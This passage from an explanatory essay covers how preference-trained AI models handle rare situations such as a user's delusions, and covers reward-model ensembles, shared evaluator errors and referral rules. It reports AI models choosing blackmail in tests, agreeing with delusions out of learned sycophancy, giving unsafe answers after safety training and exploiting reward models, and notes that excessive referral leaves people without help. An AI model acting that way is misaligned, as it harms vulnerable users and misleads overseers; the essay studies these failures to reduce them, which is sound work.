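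An assistant might similarly explain well how to answer a person with delusions, but still go along with a delusion because everyday preference pairs had rewarded agreement. Asking it about its rules would not reveal the problem. The trading world is simple, though, and the team ran most of its experiments only once.

Stories about well-behaved AIs have also given mixed results. At Anthropic, a large set of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that about 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices led to no better behaviour in realistic tests than documents about AIs making bad ones. OpenAI deliberately left out later safety training, while Anthropic got its best results by combining documents with good example conversations.

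### Interpreting a general rule in a rare case

A model has to interpret a general rule, and it has learned mostly from common contexts. Suppose the rule is to be supportive. In ordinary chats a supportive answer usually agrees with the user, so the model may also agree with a person who believes the neighbours are listening. A similar model grading the answer may well approve it.

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings on particular ones. The Model Spec's examples serve a similar purpose to those rulings, but OpenAI includes only a few, so most rare situations will not have one. OpenAI also calls deliberative alignment helpful but "not a complete solution".

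Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe behaviour can persist after training on written policies. They used seven reasoning models to train six smaller ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which resembled those they would have given before training. Many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one in more than half of eight attempts, so the models were often able to answer safely but did not do so consistently. Picking the answer that least resembled the original model's behaviour reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

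The main reply to this objection is that a stated reason may transfer better than a bare rule or an example. For instance, the rule might explain that support should help people cope and that confirming a frightening false belief can make things worse. A model trained on ordinary text about psychosis can then infer that it shouldn't agree with such a belief, even if nobody has labelled a conversation like this.

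The drop from 15% to about 3% in Anthropic's tests supports this reply. But those reasons came inside thousands of example answers, and in the trading world, descriptions without examples worked less well. The evidence so far suggests that adding reasons to examples works better than replacing examples with reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues also conclude that the combination works best.

Reasons also help only if the model detects that they apply. A prompt that offers an opportunity for blackmail contains a fairly clear ethical problem, while a question about finding a hidden microphone may show no sign of one.

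### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Developers can also make training more cautious in unfamiliar situations. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and have each one score the same answer. If the models disagree, the developer subtracts a penalty:

cautious score = average score − penalty weight × standard deviation

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, calculates the standard deviation by dividing the squared differences from the average by one less than the number of models. With three models and a penalty weight of 1, two answers could score as follows:

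| Answer | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The averages are equal, but the penalty makes training favour A. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes a stricter method that uses only the lowest score. Here that score is 3 for A and 1 for B, so training again favours A.

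The penalty weight affects how well the assistant learns. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested several weights for a related method and found that 10 worked well, while 50 kept the assistant from learning a stable strategy. Developers can also apply a penalty without further training by generating several answers and using the penalty to choose among them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this to avoid answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

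Scores from different models must be on a common scale before their disagreement can indicate uncertainty. The Bradley-Terry formula does not ensure this because it uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 3 and 1, and a second answer 4, 2 and 0. All three rate the first answer one point higher, but the spread in their raw scores makes them look uncertain. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training each model to give the two answers in a pair scores that sum to close to zero. All three models would then give about 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the false disagreement.

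Their experiments show why disagreement between reward models can be a useful warning. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models with different random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about answers from an assistant that had been trained against one of them. Ensembles of five gave better results than single models, especially when the members had been pretrained separately.

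The penalty favours replies on which the models agree, and these are not always the safer ones, so in a crisis it can help or harm. Suppose a reply that goes along with a delusion scores 5, 3 and 1 from three models, and a reply that gently questions it scores 2, 2 and 2. The first reply has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the penalty lowers its score to 1 and leaves the second at 2, so the safer reply ranks first. If the scores were swapped, the same penalty would turn a correct preference into a wrong one.

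### When all the reward models share a gap

When three models all give a reply a score of 3, they may all be right or may all have made the same mistake. If they all learned from everyday chats that people like agreement, they might all give 3 to a reply that goes along with the delusion and 1 to a reply that questions it. The standard deviation is zero for both replies, so neither is penalised and the wrong one scores two points higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training with such an ensemble leads to the behaviour that its biased average favours.

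Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect an error shared by all the evaluators from their scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 fit a true quality of 3 with no errors and a true quality of −1 with three errors of +4 equally well. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a few labels from clinicians.

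As with voting filters, shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent models:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two independent votes' worth of information. The formula gives that result for a correlation of about 0.44. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 2.2 independent votes.

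Models can partly share the same gaps in a specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 were rarely wrong together. Disagreement among the models could therefore have flagged many of the errors that voting did not correct. These models were answering legal questions rather than scoring answers, so the figures may not carry over to reward models.

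### Asking, declining and passing a case on

When an assistant has no reliable basis for an answer, it can ask a question, decline, or refer the user to a person or a specialised model. A referral can also accompany an answer. In an example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. The user says they don't need a doctor and asks for calming films. The comparison model only listed films. The model trained on written criteria warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist. It also suggested films in case the user was already following a supervised plan.

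A simple rule for when to refer compares the two costs:

refer if: chance of a bad answer × harm from a bad answer > cost of a referral

If a bad answer does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, the assistant should refer whenever the chance of a bad answer is above 1%. For a question about an obscure phone tariff, where a bad answer might do only twice as much harm as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 50%.

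The rule depends on recognising the situation. In the earlier worked example, the reward model's estimate of the chance that the agreeing reply was worse was 12%, both in ordinary chats and in a crisis, so no threshold on that estimate could send the crisis for referral without also sending the ordinary chats. Routing by a description of the situation, as OpenAI does when it moves sensitive conversations to safer models, avoids this problem only for situations that somebody has described.

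Referral can also give people in rare situations worse service. Suppose an assistant refers 2% of ordinary questions but 40% of those from a rare context, where 90% of its direct answers would have been good. Out of 1,000 questions from that context, it refers 400. If its uncertainty doesn't predict which answers are bad, 360 of those referrals are unnecessary. People in the rare context also have to wait or look elsewhere 20 times as often as everyone else.

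Some people who are referred elsewhere will not find help. A crisis service may not operate when they need it or in their language, and a specialised model trained on the same feedback may have the same gap. Referring people despite this risk is easier to justify in a crisis than for a question about an unusual spreadsheet formula.

Asking a question is often the easiest option, and it can supply the missing context. If a user complains about noisy neighbours, asking what they have heard may reveal that they believe the neighbours are discussing them through the wall. But questions can annoy users, and OpenAI's tests include one for unnecessary clarification.

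Referring every case of a certain kind to a specialist also prevents the developer from learning how well direct answers would work for those cases. With the user's permission, the developer could record how the specialist handled a case and use that as a new example.

### Reporting what the filters discarded

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished dataset which situations were removed. A dataset report could record exclusions as clinical tr                reports do, listing them by context and by rule. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

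| Context | Sampled | Dropped for disagreement | Dropped by confidence filter | Dropped by minimum of ten | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2,000 | 400 | 480 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Psychosis | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| No category | 1,000 | 400 | 240 | 0 | 360 |

Together the three rows keep 49% of their examples, but one context has disappeared. The report would also need to give the exact rules, the order in which the developer applied them, and how it sorted prompts into contexts. A Good-Turing estimate could indicate what share of use falls in contexts absent from the sample.

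Readers also need a way to judge whether the discarded labels were any good. Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs for this: the same question asked in different sessions, equivalent questions in different words, answers in random order, and records that link judgements to annotators. Developers have to plan most of this before they collect the labels.

A sample of the discarded examples would show whether a filter had removed careless labels or sensible judgements about difficult conversations. The developer should sample each context separately. If the filters discard 17,600 examples and 40 of them concern psychosis, a random sample of 100 from all the discarded examples has only about a 20% chance of including even one about psychosis.

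To protect users' privacy, a developer could publish invented cases that resemble the discarded ones, let outside clinicians read the originals in confidence, and report small counts as "fewer than ten". The developer should still report when a context has no examples left, because "fewer than ten" could mean a few labels or none.
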